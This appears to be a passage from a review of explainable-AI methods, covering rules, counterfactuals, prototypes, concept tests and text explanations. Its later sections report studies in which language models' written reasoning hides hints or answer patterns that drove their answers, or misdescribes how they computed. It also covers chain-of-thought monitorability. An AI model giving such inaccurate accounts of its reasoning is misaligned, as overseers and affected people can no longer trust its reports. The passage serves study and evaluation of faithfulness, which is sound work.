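State and colleagues compared anchors with rules from a surrogate tree on the census data. With a required confidence of 95 per cent, the tree's rules were more precise (98 per cent against 93) and covered much more of the data (69 per cent against 17), but the tree supplied a rule for only 70 per cent of people, while the anchor software always returned one. Averages like these favour a method that gives no rule for difficult cases, so a fair comparison has to include the share of people who get an explanation.

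### When rules get too long

Both kinds of rule become more accurate as they grow. A tree three questions deep has at most 8 rules, but one ten questions deep can have 1,024. The one-line loan formula would need many rules, because each step along the slope needs its own. For example, the limit is 6 years in the job for applicants with an income up to 35 and a debt of at least 20, but 8 years for those with an income up to 30.

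*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured how much harder explanations become for readers as they get longer. The researchers wrote rules about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that no participant could rely on prior knowledge. The rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines. After the researchers excluded people who failed the practice questions, 367 participants remained across six experiments.

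Each extra line added about one second to the time readers took to answer correctly. Each newly defined concept, a combination of conditions that recurred in the rules, added about six seconds. Naming such a combination and referring back to it made readers 8 to 13 seconds slower than writing it out in full. Length had no clear effect on accuracy, perhaps because readers were told to put accuracy before speed. A loan officer with many cases to review might well put speed first.

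People sometimes find longer rules more plausible than shorter ones. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) asked participants to choose the more plausible of two rules. They preferred the longer rule on two of the four datasets and did not favour the shorter rule on the other two. Extra conditions may make a rule more convincing but slower to use, so a study that only asks for opinions could favour rules that would slow people down in practice.

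Lage and colleagues also found that participants made more mistakes when working out whether changing one input would change the result than when predicting the result. A counterfactual explanation gives people this information directly, so they don't have to work it out.

### Counterfactuals

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling people what would have led to a different decision. In the paper's example, a person who earned £30,000 learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The same change works for the applicant in the loan example, whose score would rise from 10 to exactly 40.

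To find such a statement, the software searches for a new input x′ that changes the output and stays close to the original input x:

min over x′, max over λ:  λ ( f(x′) − y′ )² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the new input x′, and y′ is the desired output, in this case 40. The squared term penalises missing the target, and the distance d penalises moving away from the applicant's real details. The software solves for x′, raises the weight λ and repeats until the output is close enough to the target. It also starts from several random points, which may lead to different answers.

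The choice of d has a large effect. If the software adds up the squared changes in each feature, the closest solution for the loan applicant is roughly 1.6 more income, 2.4 less debt and 3.9 more years in the job, which is three instructions at once. Wachter and colleagues prefer to add up the absolute changes and divide each by the feature's typical spread:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of feature k's values from their median. Using absolute changes tends to leave most features unchanged, and dividing them by MADₖ stops the search from favouring a feature just because of its units.

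Wachter and colleagues tested several distance measures on a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. With plain squared distance, one counterfactual gave a student a race value of 0.3, although the data allowed only 0 and 1. When the researchers restricted race to those two values, another student's counterfactual raised the earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4. The weighted absolute distance left earlier grades unchanged and produced short explanations, such as that a student would need an exam score of 34.0 for an average prediction.

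For both Black students among the five examples, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. But as Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it reveals only some of the features on which a decision depends.

### Measuring a counterfactual

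Five properties come up most often. A counterfactual is *valid* if the model gives the desired output for it. *Proximity* is its distance from the original, and *sparsity* is the number of features that change. *Diversity* is how much several counterfactuals for the same person differ from one another. *Actionability* is whether the person could make the change. For the loan applicant, suppose the typical spread is 10 for income, 5 for debt and 2 for years in the job:

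| Change | New score | Valid? | Features changed | Distance | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income +15 | 40 | Yes | 1 | 1.5 | With a large pay rise |
| Debt −10 | 40 | Yes | 1 | 2.0 | With enough savings |
| Years +6 | 40 | Yes | 1 | 3.0 | No |
| Income +5, debt −5, years +1 | 40 | Yes | 3 | 2.0 | Not for a year |
| Income +5 | 20 | No | 1 | 0.5 | Perhaps |

A counterfactual that requires six more years in the job is valid and perfectly sparse, but useless to someone who needs a loan this month. Software can avoid it by treating years in the job as fixed, though someone has to specify this because the formula doesn't distinguish features people can change from those they can't.

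Even validity is hard to guarantee. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, a widely available method that steers the search towards typical cases of the desired class found valid counterfactuals for fewer than half the test cases in each of three datasets. The same study uses "diversity" to mean how unrelated the changed features are within one counterfactual, not whether a person is offered several options.

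Proximity depends on the search method as well as the definition. State and colleagues compared their tool with DiCE, a program that looks for several different counterfactuals. On the census data, the closest of five DiCE counterfactuals was on average more than ten times as far from the original as the closest one from their tool. DiCE's search for variety probably explains part of the gap. Their tool also searches a surrogate tree, so a very close counterfactual may cross the tree's boundary without crossing the model's.

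A closer counterfactual is not always better. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a house with 2.312 rooms, which is very close to a house with 2 rooms but makes no sense. They cite an experiment by Laugel and colleagues in which up to 36 per cent of the counterfactuals from some methods fell outside the range of realistic data. The problem is worse with images, because the smallest pixel change that flips a classifier's output can be too slight for a person to see. The resulting counterfactual is valid and extremely close to the original, but it explains nothing to the viewer.

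### Many answers, and changes that do not help

Several changes can be equally good. With the spreads in the table, the smallest change is to income. If debts at the bank varied twice as much, with a typical spread of 10, cutting debt by 10 would have a distance of 1.0 and become the smallest change. The applicant, the formula and the effort of finding the money would all be the same.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that one assumption people overlook is that the training data alone can put different features on a common scale. They also warn that choosing what to highlight gives the decision maker unchecked power. For example, a bank that sells debt consolidation would have a reason to mention an applicant's debt. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people a varied set of counterfactuals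 instead of only the closest. This reduces the bank's discretion, but someone still has to decide which counterfactuals to include.

Changing one feature may also change another. Suppose the applicant takes a better-paid job with an income of 45. The counterfactual score of 40 was based on 2 years in the job, but the new job resets this to 0, so the score is 90 − 60 + 0 = 30, and the bank refuses again. The applicant would have needed an income of 50. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) argues that ignoring such dependencies can make the advice needlessly demanding or impossible to follow, and that advice about actions requires a causal account of how the features affect one another.

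Wachter and colleagues knew that their method treated features as independent. They defend it partly on the grounds that people can also use counterfactuals to find errors in their own records. If a bank has recorded an applicant's debt as 20 when it was 10, the counterfactual "with a debt of 10, you would have got the loan" gives the applicant grounds for a complaint, and no causal model is needed. That defence is sound for correcting records, but not for advising people what to do next.

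Some changes affect little besides the score. For example, the applicant could borrow 10 from a relative, pay off half the recorded debt and get the loan, while still owing the same total. Wachter and colleagues note that a counterfactual describes what a decision depends on and need not reflect reality. In their example, someone trusts a person only because that person is a Capricorn. It is true that they would not trust the same person born in another month, but this reveals nothing about who is trustworthy. If people can satisfy a counterfactual without becoming more likely to repay, that suggests to the bank that its model may be flawed.

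The advice may also stop working if the model changes. To simulate retraining on new data, State and colleagues split the census data in half and trained a tree on each half. For one person, the first tree's nearest counterfactual was a capital gain just above $5,095. The second tree required more than $5,119, so anyone who had followed the original advice exactly would have just missed the new threshold. This difference is tiny, but a bank that changes its lending policy could move the threshold much further.

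### How few counterfactual methods researchers had tested

Counterfactuals are a user-centred format, but they have had little testing with users. Keane and colleagues reviewed 100 counterfactual methods and found 25 papers that tested the proposed method on people. Only 7 compared it with another method in a user study. The review's often-quoted figure of 21 per cent seems to come from dividing those 25 papers by all 117 in the survey, which included user studies that proposed no method.

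Most existing tests compared counterfactuals with no explanation, and most of these found some benefit. They did not show which method was better, or whether the properties that the methods optimised mattered to people. When a group at the University of Ulm varied the number of changed features, participants rated counterfactuals with two or three changes well above those with one. This result undermines the assumption, basic to the design of many methods, that a counterfactual should change as few features as possible.

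Newer studies are larger, but their findings are mixed. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) cites two experiments by Warren and colleagues with over 330 participants in total. Counterfactuals helped people predict a system's outputs better than causal explanations or no explanation, and those that changed only categorical features were easier to understand than those that changed both categorical and numerical ones. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Tominaga and colleagues, in which the closest and sparsest counterfactuals often weren't the ones users preferred. Studies comparing methods have also grown. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) lists one with 135 participants and another with 500, both about how practical the advice seemed.

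The 2026 comparison of metrics with user perception, in which 167 participants rated 85 counterfactuals, suggests that no single rule about size suits every task. The researchers concluded that people preferred few, small changes when the model classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, but fuller explanations when it estimated obesity levels. For heart disease, no metric had a clear relationship with the ratings. With only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships.

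*Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) suggests that results may also be mixed because researchers are using counterfactuals where they don't fit. Most studies imagine one person who gets one decision and one explanation, as in the loan example. That project began with dairy farmers who were trying out models that predicted disease in their animals and had to make sense of many related predictions. A separate counterfactual for every cow is a poor way to learn why a whole group is at risk.

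### Similar cases

An explanation can also point to other cases. Keane and colleagues give the example of telling an applicant that the bank refused the loan because their profile resembles those of other applicants it refused. Some methods choose the most similar past case. Others choose prototypes, a small set of cases that together represent what the model has learned about a class.

The bank could show the refused applicant someone with an income of 31, a debt of 21 and 2 years in the job, whose score was 9. This would show that the model treats two similar people alike, but not which of their similarities mattered. Someone with an income of 60, a debt of 40 and 2 years in the job has the same score as the applicant, 10, but few loan officers would consider the two similar. Whoever designs the explanation must choose whether to measure similarity by the inputs or by how the model treats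 them.

The choice is harder to see in neural networks. *This Looks Like That*, by Chen and colleagues, describes an image classifier that compares parts of a photograph with prototype patches from its training images. The reader sees one bird's head next to another but, as with a heatmap, can't tell whether the network matched the shape of the beak, the colour or the lighting. To find out, a researcher would have to alter one of these at a time and check whether the similarity score changes.

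Prototypes can also be evaluated by fidelity and size. To measure fidelity, a developer can assign each new case to the class of its nearest prototype and count how often this matches the model's prediction. Adding prototypes usually improves the agreement, but eventually makes the set too large for anyone to study. A person who resembles none of the prototypes is a hard case, because the system will still display the nearest one.

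A similar real case with the opposite outcome can serve as a counterfactual. For example, a past applicant with an income of 33, a debt of 13 and 3 years in the job scored 42 and got the loan. This person existed, so the combination of features is realistic, which an artificial counterfactual can't guarantee, but all three features differ from those of the rejected applicant. Keane and colleagues show the same trade-off in recordings of brain activity. The nearest real recording from the other class was about ten times as far from the original as an artificial one, but the artificial one contained an unnatural spike. They doubt that users would find either plausible.

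### Influential training cases

The most similar training case may not be the one that affected the prediction most. Influence is the change in a prediction when a developer removes one case from the training data and retrains the model. Suppose the bank had learned its formula from past loans, and leaving out one borrower who defaulted would raise the applicant's score from 10 to 12. That borrower's influence on the score would be +2.

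Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017, use gradients to estimate how removing a training case would change a model's predictions. This avoids retraining the model once for every case, which would take far too long for a large model. A developer can check the estimates by removing a few cases, retraining, and comparing the results.

Influence is most useful for finding bad data. If a prediction depends heavily on one borrower's record, and the bank mistakenly listed that borrower's repaid loan as a default, the developer knows what to fix. The applicant learns much less. A stranger's default may have lowered their score, but they can't change it or tell from it which of their own details counted against them.

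This measure can understate the influence of duplicates. If the training data contain the same borrower twice, removing one copy may change almost nothing because the other remains, but removing both might change the decision. A list of the most influential individual cases can therefore miss a group of cases that together have a large influence.

### Concepts

Pixels and single measurements are often too small a unit for the question a person has in mind. A doctor may want to know whether a model responds to a type of lesion, and a zoologist whether it recognises zebras by their stripes. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, tests a trained network for such concepts:

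1. Collect pictures that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures.
2. Run the network on both sets and record the activations, the numbers that one of its layers produces.
3. Train a simple linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction that leads from random towards striped is the concept vector.
4. For each zebra picture, calculate whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra".

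The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which a step towards "striped" makes the network more confident of a zebra. It depends only on the direction of the change, so a concept that raises confidence slightly in every picture still gets a perfect score of 1.

A network's layer may have thousands of activations, so a linear classifier can often separate even two random sets of pictures. Finding a concept vector therefore does not prove that the network uses the concept. Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with many random sets and accept a concept only if its scores differ reliably from those that random pictures produce. Another useful check is whether the classifier recognises the concept in pictures it was not trained on.

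These checks detect accidental patterns but not a badly chosen set of examples. If most of the striped pictures show animals on grass, the concept vector may partly represent grass in every repetition.

The loan formula shows how a developer can read a concept into a model. Suppose the developer wants to know whether the formula responds to "financial strain" and collects examples of customers in difficulty. These customers have larger debts and have also spent less time in their jobs. If the resulting direction is one more unit of debt and one year less in the job, a step along it lowers the score by 3 + 5 = 8 points for every applicant. "Financial strain" therefore gets a perfect TCAV score for refusal. Yet 5 of the 8 points come from time in the job, which the developer may never have thought of as strain and which affects the score even for applicants with no debt.

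## Explanations in words, including those written by language models

A natural-language explanation is free text, such as "The bank refused this loan mainly because of low income." Readers can follow it without training, unlike a heatmap or a concept score. But four different procedures can produce that same sentence, and the applicant learns something about the bank's model only if the procedure makes the text depend on what the model computed.

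### What ties the text to the model

The simplest method is to have a program calculate the applicant's SHAP values and insert them into a template such as "Compared with an average applicant, your income lowered your score by 20 points, your debt by 15 and your time in the job by 10." Every number comes from the attribution, so the sentence is exactly as faithful as the bar chart it replaces. Careless wording can still mislead. "We refused the loan because of your income" omits the comparison with the average applicant and suggests that income alone decided the outcome.

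A developer could instead train a text generator on old letters in which loan officers justified their refusals. Jacovi and Goldberg warned about this kind of system. Its only inputs are the applicant's details and the decision, so if the officers usually blamed a short time in the job, the generator will too, whatever formula produced the decision.

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can also retell the SHAP values in prose. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Explingo, in which one language model writes the narrative and another grades it for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. Checking the narrative against the SHAP values is fairly easy, and the problems are usually in what the language model adds. For example, "Your income is low for your level of debt,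 so repayments would strain your budget" sounds like a reason, but the loan formula has no term for income relative to debt. Even a narrative that matches the SHAP values perfectly is only as faithful to the formula as those values are.

In all of these cases the formula made the decision. The bank could instead ask a language model for both a decision on the application and a reason. If the reason comes after the decision, the same network produces both, but nothing guarantees that the reason describes how the network reached the decision. If the model writes out its reasoning first, which is called chain of thought, each word becomes part of the input for the next. The reasoning can therefore affect the decision, but the decision also depends on calculations inside the network that never appear as words.

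*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Lindsey and colleagues, who looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model partly relied on something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. But when asked how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying, as taught in school.

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for written reasoning to be a faithful explanation. Each step must matter, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the answer. The answer must really depend on the steps. The text must include every decisive factor, though not every internal calculation. Finally, the reasoning must be sound, though they concede that this is not strictly required. This last condition is odd, since a faithful account of bad reasoning would contain bad reasoning.

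Many researchers assume that a language model's written reasoning is a true account of its computation. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025. In 21.7 per cent of them, the central method or a safety claim depended on this assumption. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

### Resemblance to human text

Researchers often grade generated explanations by comparing them with human-written ones. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many of the words and short phrases in the generated text also appear in the human-written text. METEOR also gives credit for synonyms and different forms of the same word. CIDEr, designed for image captions, gives more weight to phrases that are rare in the rest of the dataset.

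Suppose a loan officer wrote "The bank refused the loan because the applicant changed jobs recently." A generator that produces the same sentence gets the best possible BLEU score. The sentence "This applicant lost 20 points for low income and 15 for high debt" is a better account of the formula, but its BLEU score is zero because it shares only the word "applicant" with the officer's version. BLEU doesn't take the formula into account, so both scores would stay the same if the bank stopped counting time in the job.

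Overlap scores can show whether a generator writes like the people in its training data, which is a form of plausibility. They remain in use partly because few computed metrics exist for text. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) measures plausibility separately from faithfulness. It asks a language model to edit an input so that the model's own prediction would change, and scores faithfulness by whether the prediction does change. It separately scores overlap with the evidence that people marked as relevant.

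### Planting a hint

To test faithfulness, a researcher has to intervene and see what happens. The most common test plants a hint:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

In the loan example, the hint might be a note that the branch manager would refuse this applicant. If adding the note changes the decision from approval to refusal, but the explanation mentions only income and debt, then the explanation has omitted the reason for the change.

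According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always in the same position. The models then picked that position even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent, and the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested whether two reasoning models, which are trained to write long working before they answer, would acknowledge hints they had been given. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in about 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 per cent.

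*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The models switched to a hinted wrong answer in 10,276 of the scored cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether they acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and averaged 69.7 per cent. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often.

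DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice its rate in the earlier study. That doesn't mean it had improved. Young's hints were more explicit, his judge may have been more lenient, and the model itself may have changed. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, shows how much the judging alone can matter. He scored the same 10,276 cases with Claude Sonnet 4 and with a keyword search that passed unclear cases to three other language models:

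| Hint | Keywords and three judges | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor favours this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| You chose this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| The answer is in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| The answer comes from a stolen answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% |

With the professor hint, for example, the two methods can disagree when a model mentions the professor, works through the problem and arrives at the professor's answer. A keyword search counts the mention, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The choice of method also changed the ranking of the models, with Qwen3.5-27B first by one method and seventh by the other. Rates from studies that use different judges are therefore not comparable.

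Whether the researcher checks the reasoning or the final answer matters even more. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. An applicant who receives only the final answer would not learn about the manager's note, even though the reasoning mentioned it.

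Because step 3 discards every case where the hint had no effect, a model that mentioned every hint would get a perfect score. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), which trains models to report what influenced them, avoids this problem by balancing its test cases so that any fixed strategy scores zero. It also builds a separate test set for each model, since an insertion that influences one model may not affect another.

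### Unfaithful or only incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. No short text can include everything that happened in a network, so a missing hint does not prove that the rest of the text is false. In their own hint tests on three small models, at least 80 per cent of the cases counted as unfaithful, and they then applied other tests to those cases.

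One test replaces all the reasoning text with three dots. If the answer changes, the reasoning contributed to it. This happened in up to 60 per cent of cases for Llama-3.2-3B, depending on the hint. Another test makes the model unlearn a single reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. For the same model, at least half of the cases where this test was possible contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava also had the models write many explanations for each question. With 16 attempts, Gemma-3-4B had an almost 90 per cent chance of mentioning a professor's hint at least once. For hints in metadata or visual markings, extra attempts made little difference.

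Reasoning that leaves out the hint can therefore still help to produce the answer, so it is not mere decoration. But this is of limited use to the loan applicant, who receives one explanation rather than sixteen. If the manager's note changed the decision, then however researchers label the omission, an explanation about income and debt leaves out the one fact that would give the applicant grounds for complaint.

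Tests that edit the explanation can count a made-up explanation as faithful. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), a model rewrites its explanation to support a different answer, then reads the new version in a fresh session. If its answer changes to match, the original explanation counts as faithful. But a model that follows whatever explanation it reads would pass this test even if it had made up the original.

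Researchers have therefore started to evaluate the faithfulness tests themselves. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), some have collected reasoning that experts labelled as faithful or unfaithful, and others have built tasks in which the output shows which intermediate steps must have taken place.

### Predicting the model's other answers

Planted hints are also becoming less useful because they seldom mislead stronger models, which leaves few cases to score. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't depend on misleading the model. If an explanation reveals how a model decides, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Someone who reads "I refused this loan because the debt is too high" should be better at guessing whether the model would approve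 a similar applicant with less debt.

In their experiment, another language model plays the observer. It sees a case, the tested model's answer and a second real case that differs in at most two features. It predicts the tested model's answer to the second case, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

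If the observer is right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 86 per cent with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30 per cent.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 models, on 7,000 pairs of cases about topics such as heart disease, income and employees leaving their jobs. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11 to 37 per cent, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. The average gain was 42.8 per cent for diabetes but 6 per cent for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

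Depending on the model, 5 to 15 per cent of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

Any sensible explanation might produce some of the gain, regardless of who wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for the GPT-5 family and from 30.2 to 28.0 per cent for Claude 4.5, with similar drops for three other families. They take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The drop is consistent but small. Roughly nine-tenths of the benefit remained after the swap, so an outsider who saw only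 the case and the answer could have supplied most of it.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) study behaviour that nobody planted. An automated investigator searches a model's responses for odd behaviour, then edits the prompt and reruns the model to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. This direct test supported the explanation that the original names had misled the model.

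Karvonen and colleagues also gave an observer three tools that read a model's internal activity. None improved the observer's predictions beyond what it achieved by reading the conversation. One tool describes the activity in prose, but its descriptions stated an explicit cause and effect only 0.6 per cent of the time for edits that changed the model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points in tests with hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. A good score on planted hints may be weak evidence about explanations in everyday use.

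### Reasoning models in late 2026

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. None of the three had reported a full set of faithfulness tests. A full set would include hints, to detect justifications that a model makes up afterwards, deletions or alterations of the reasoning, to check that its content matters, and paraphrases. If the model performs worse when its reasoning is paraphrased with the same meaning, the exact wording was carrying information that a reader can't see.

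Anthropic's audits still find unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models. OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was less faithful in some scenarios than a previous-generation model. Google DeepMind does not report faithfulness scores systematically. Because each company uses its own tests, these mixed results do not establish a trend.

GPT-6 Astra can also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. This could weaken the link between the written reasoning and the answer, because reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform the task (*Legibility is Not Interpretability*, 2026). The same paper cites Boppana and colleagues, who found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

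### What fluent text does to its readers

The best argument for text is that people can understand it and ask questions. The applicant might ask, "Would you have approved me with a debt of 10?" A chatbot that can run the formula will correctly answer yes, but one that can't will probably reply just as confidently, even if its answer is wrong.

People also like text. Marusich and colleagues cite a study of XAIStories, a system that turns SHAP values and counterfactuals into narratives. General users found the narratives more convincing than the SHAP values in 93 per cent of cases, and more convincing than the counterfactuals in 90 per cent. They also tended to understand the model much better when they read narratives instead of raw SHAP values, but they did not agree with its decisions more often.

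Marusich and colleagues tested whether explanations written by a language model lead to better decisions. They recruited 320 people. Half judged whether a person earned above a certain income, and the other half judged whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw the person's details and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 67 to 76 per cent of cases. One group received no explanation, and the others read a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation by the same model. Each participant made 20 decisions.

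The explanations did not significantly change accuracy. Participants followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and there was weaker evidence of the same effect with a mildly persuasive one. Extremely persuasive explanations increased reliance less and slowed participants down. Much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, which would explain why accuracy did not improve, although this part of the analysis was exploratory.

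Whether explanations improve accuracy depends on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) first had 27 people solve visual puzzles, and seeing an AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent. Adding an explanation, either text or a heatmap, left accuracy almost unchanged, at 48.8 per cent, but made people more confident. In a later study with logic questions from the American law school admission test, participants who saw both the AI's answer and its text explanation got 72.5 per cent right, against 48.5 per cent for those who saw only the answer and 55.5 per cent for those who read a human expert's explanation. Each group had only 20 people, but the difference is large. Even so, the participants with AI explanations corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes.

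The difference probably arises because readers can check a logical argument against the question, and a good argument helps them whether or not it reflects how the AI got its answer. The loan applicant, however, can't tell from the text whether the decision depended on their income, even though they can confirm that their income is 30.

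## How reviews classify formats, and which are used most

Reviewers classify explanation formats differently, and their choices affect which format appears most common. For example, a sentence attributing a loan refusal to low income may come from a SHAP template, a text generator trained on old letters, or a chatbot. A reviewer has to decide whether to count these as one format or several.

### Three classifications

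The simplest classification, by appearance, sorts explanations into numeric, rule-based, textual, visual and mixed. *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats* (Vilone and Longo, 2021) uses these five classes, and *A Systematic Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Islam, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) adopts them from it.

Nauta and colleagues use 14 types, which they separated or merged depending on whether researchers would need different metrics to evaluate them. Three are kinds of feature attribution. Feature importance is a list of scores, a heatmap spreads scores over two or more dimensions, and localisation marks words or image patches as either relevant or irrelevant. Rules, decision trees, prototypes, text, graphs and readable models such as the loan formula each have their own type. So do feature plots, which show how features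 relate to one another or to the prediction. Three more types explain a network's internal representation of its inputs by breaking it into separately meaningful parts, plotting it, or generating artificial images that illustrate it. The last type is "other".

Dembinsky and colleagues use only five types: feature attributions, concepts, examples, surrogates and natural language. They were classifying evaluation metrics, so their types reflect what a metric takes as input. They leave out models that people can read directly, so the loan formula fits none of their types.

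Explanations from the earlier sections end up in quite different places:

| Explanation | By appearance | Nauta's 14 types | Dembinsky's five types |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values for the applicant | Numeric, visual or mixed | Feature importance | Feature attribution |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | Visual | Heatmap | Feature attribution |
| Image patches selected by LIME | Visual | Localisation | Feature attribution and surrogate |
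| Anchor | Rule-based | Decision rules | Surrogate |
| TCAV score for stripes | Numeric | Prototypes | Concept |
| "With an income of 45, you would have got the loan" | Textual | Text | Example |
| SHAP values in a template sentence | Textual | Text | Feature attribution |
| Reason written by a language model | Textual | Text | Natural language |

The applicant's SHAP values count as numeric in a list (−20, −15, −10), visual in a bar chart, and mixed if the chart comes with a written summary, though the calculation is the same each time. Dembinsky and colleagues would call all three a feature attribution. Nauta and colleagues would put the list and the bar chart in the same category, but they have a separate type for text.

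Reviews disagree most about how to classify counterfactuals. Dembinsky and colleagues treat a counterfactual as an example because it is a possible input to the model, such as an applicant with an income of 45. Nauta and colleagues don't give counterfactuals their own type. They accept that a counterfactual answers a different kind of question, but argue that it is still presented in one of the existing forms. The metrics they list for counterfactuals apply variously to text, prototypes, decision rules and artificially generated images. Counterfactual methods therefore fall under at least four types, and the review's percentages don't show how common they were.

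*Tertiary Review on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review of 40 earlier systematic reviews, uses Nauta and colleagues' types but adds counterfactuals, arguing that they have gained attention and deserve their own class. It defines counterfactuals as artificially generated data points, so a real past applicant who had slightly less debt and got the loan would not count as one. Reviewers don't seem to be converging on a classification. In 2026, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* listed counterfactuals and examples as separate types, while Dembinsky and colleagues published a scheme in which one is a type of the other.

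Classifying explanations by appearance is useful for interface designers, but it's a poor guide to choosing a test. "Visual" covers both a heatmap and a drawing of a surrogate decision tree. A researcher can test the heatmap by deleting the highlighted pixels and rerunning the model, but would test the tree by checking its fidelity to the model. Dembinsky and colleagues' types are a better guide to choosing tests, although some methods, such as LIME, belong to two types.

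### What the counts say

Islam and colleagues reviewed 137 articles. They classed 52 as visual, 35 as mixed, 17 as rule-based, 14 as textual and 10 as numeric. These five groups account for 128 of the articles.

Nauta and colleagues searched twelve major computer-science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for papers whose titles contained words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". They found 606 papers and removed workshop papers, tutorials and other companion pieces, which left 494. Of these, 361 introduced, applied or evaluated a method for explaining a machine-learning model, and 312 introduced a new one. The format counts cover those 312:

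| Type | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Feature importance | 27% |
| Heatmap | 21% |
| Localisation | 21% |
| Text | 12% |
| Prototypes | 11% |
| Disentanglement (separately meaningful parts) | 10% |
| Graph | 9% |
| Decision rules | 7% |
| Each of the other six types | 4–5% |

Different labels probably explain most of the apparent conflict between the two reviews. Numeric explanations are the rarest class in Islam and colleagues' review, while feature importance, which consists of numbers, is the most common type in Nauta and colleagues'. Researchers usually draw feature scores as charts, so a classification by appearance counts them as visual or mixed.

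Even where the labels match, the two reviews' figures don't measure the same thing. Islam and colleagues put an explanation that combines text with a picture under "mixed", whereas Nauta and colleagues count such a paper under both types. Text has a share of 10 per cent in one review and 12 per cent in the other, but if all 35 mixed articles included some text, 36 per cent of the articles in Islam and colleagues' sample would contain text.

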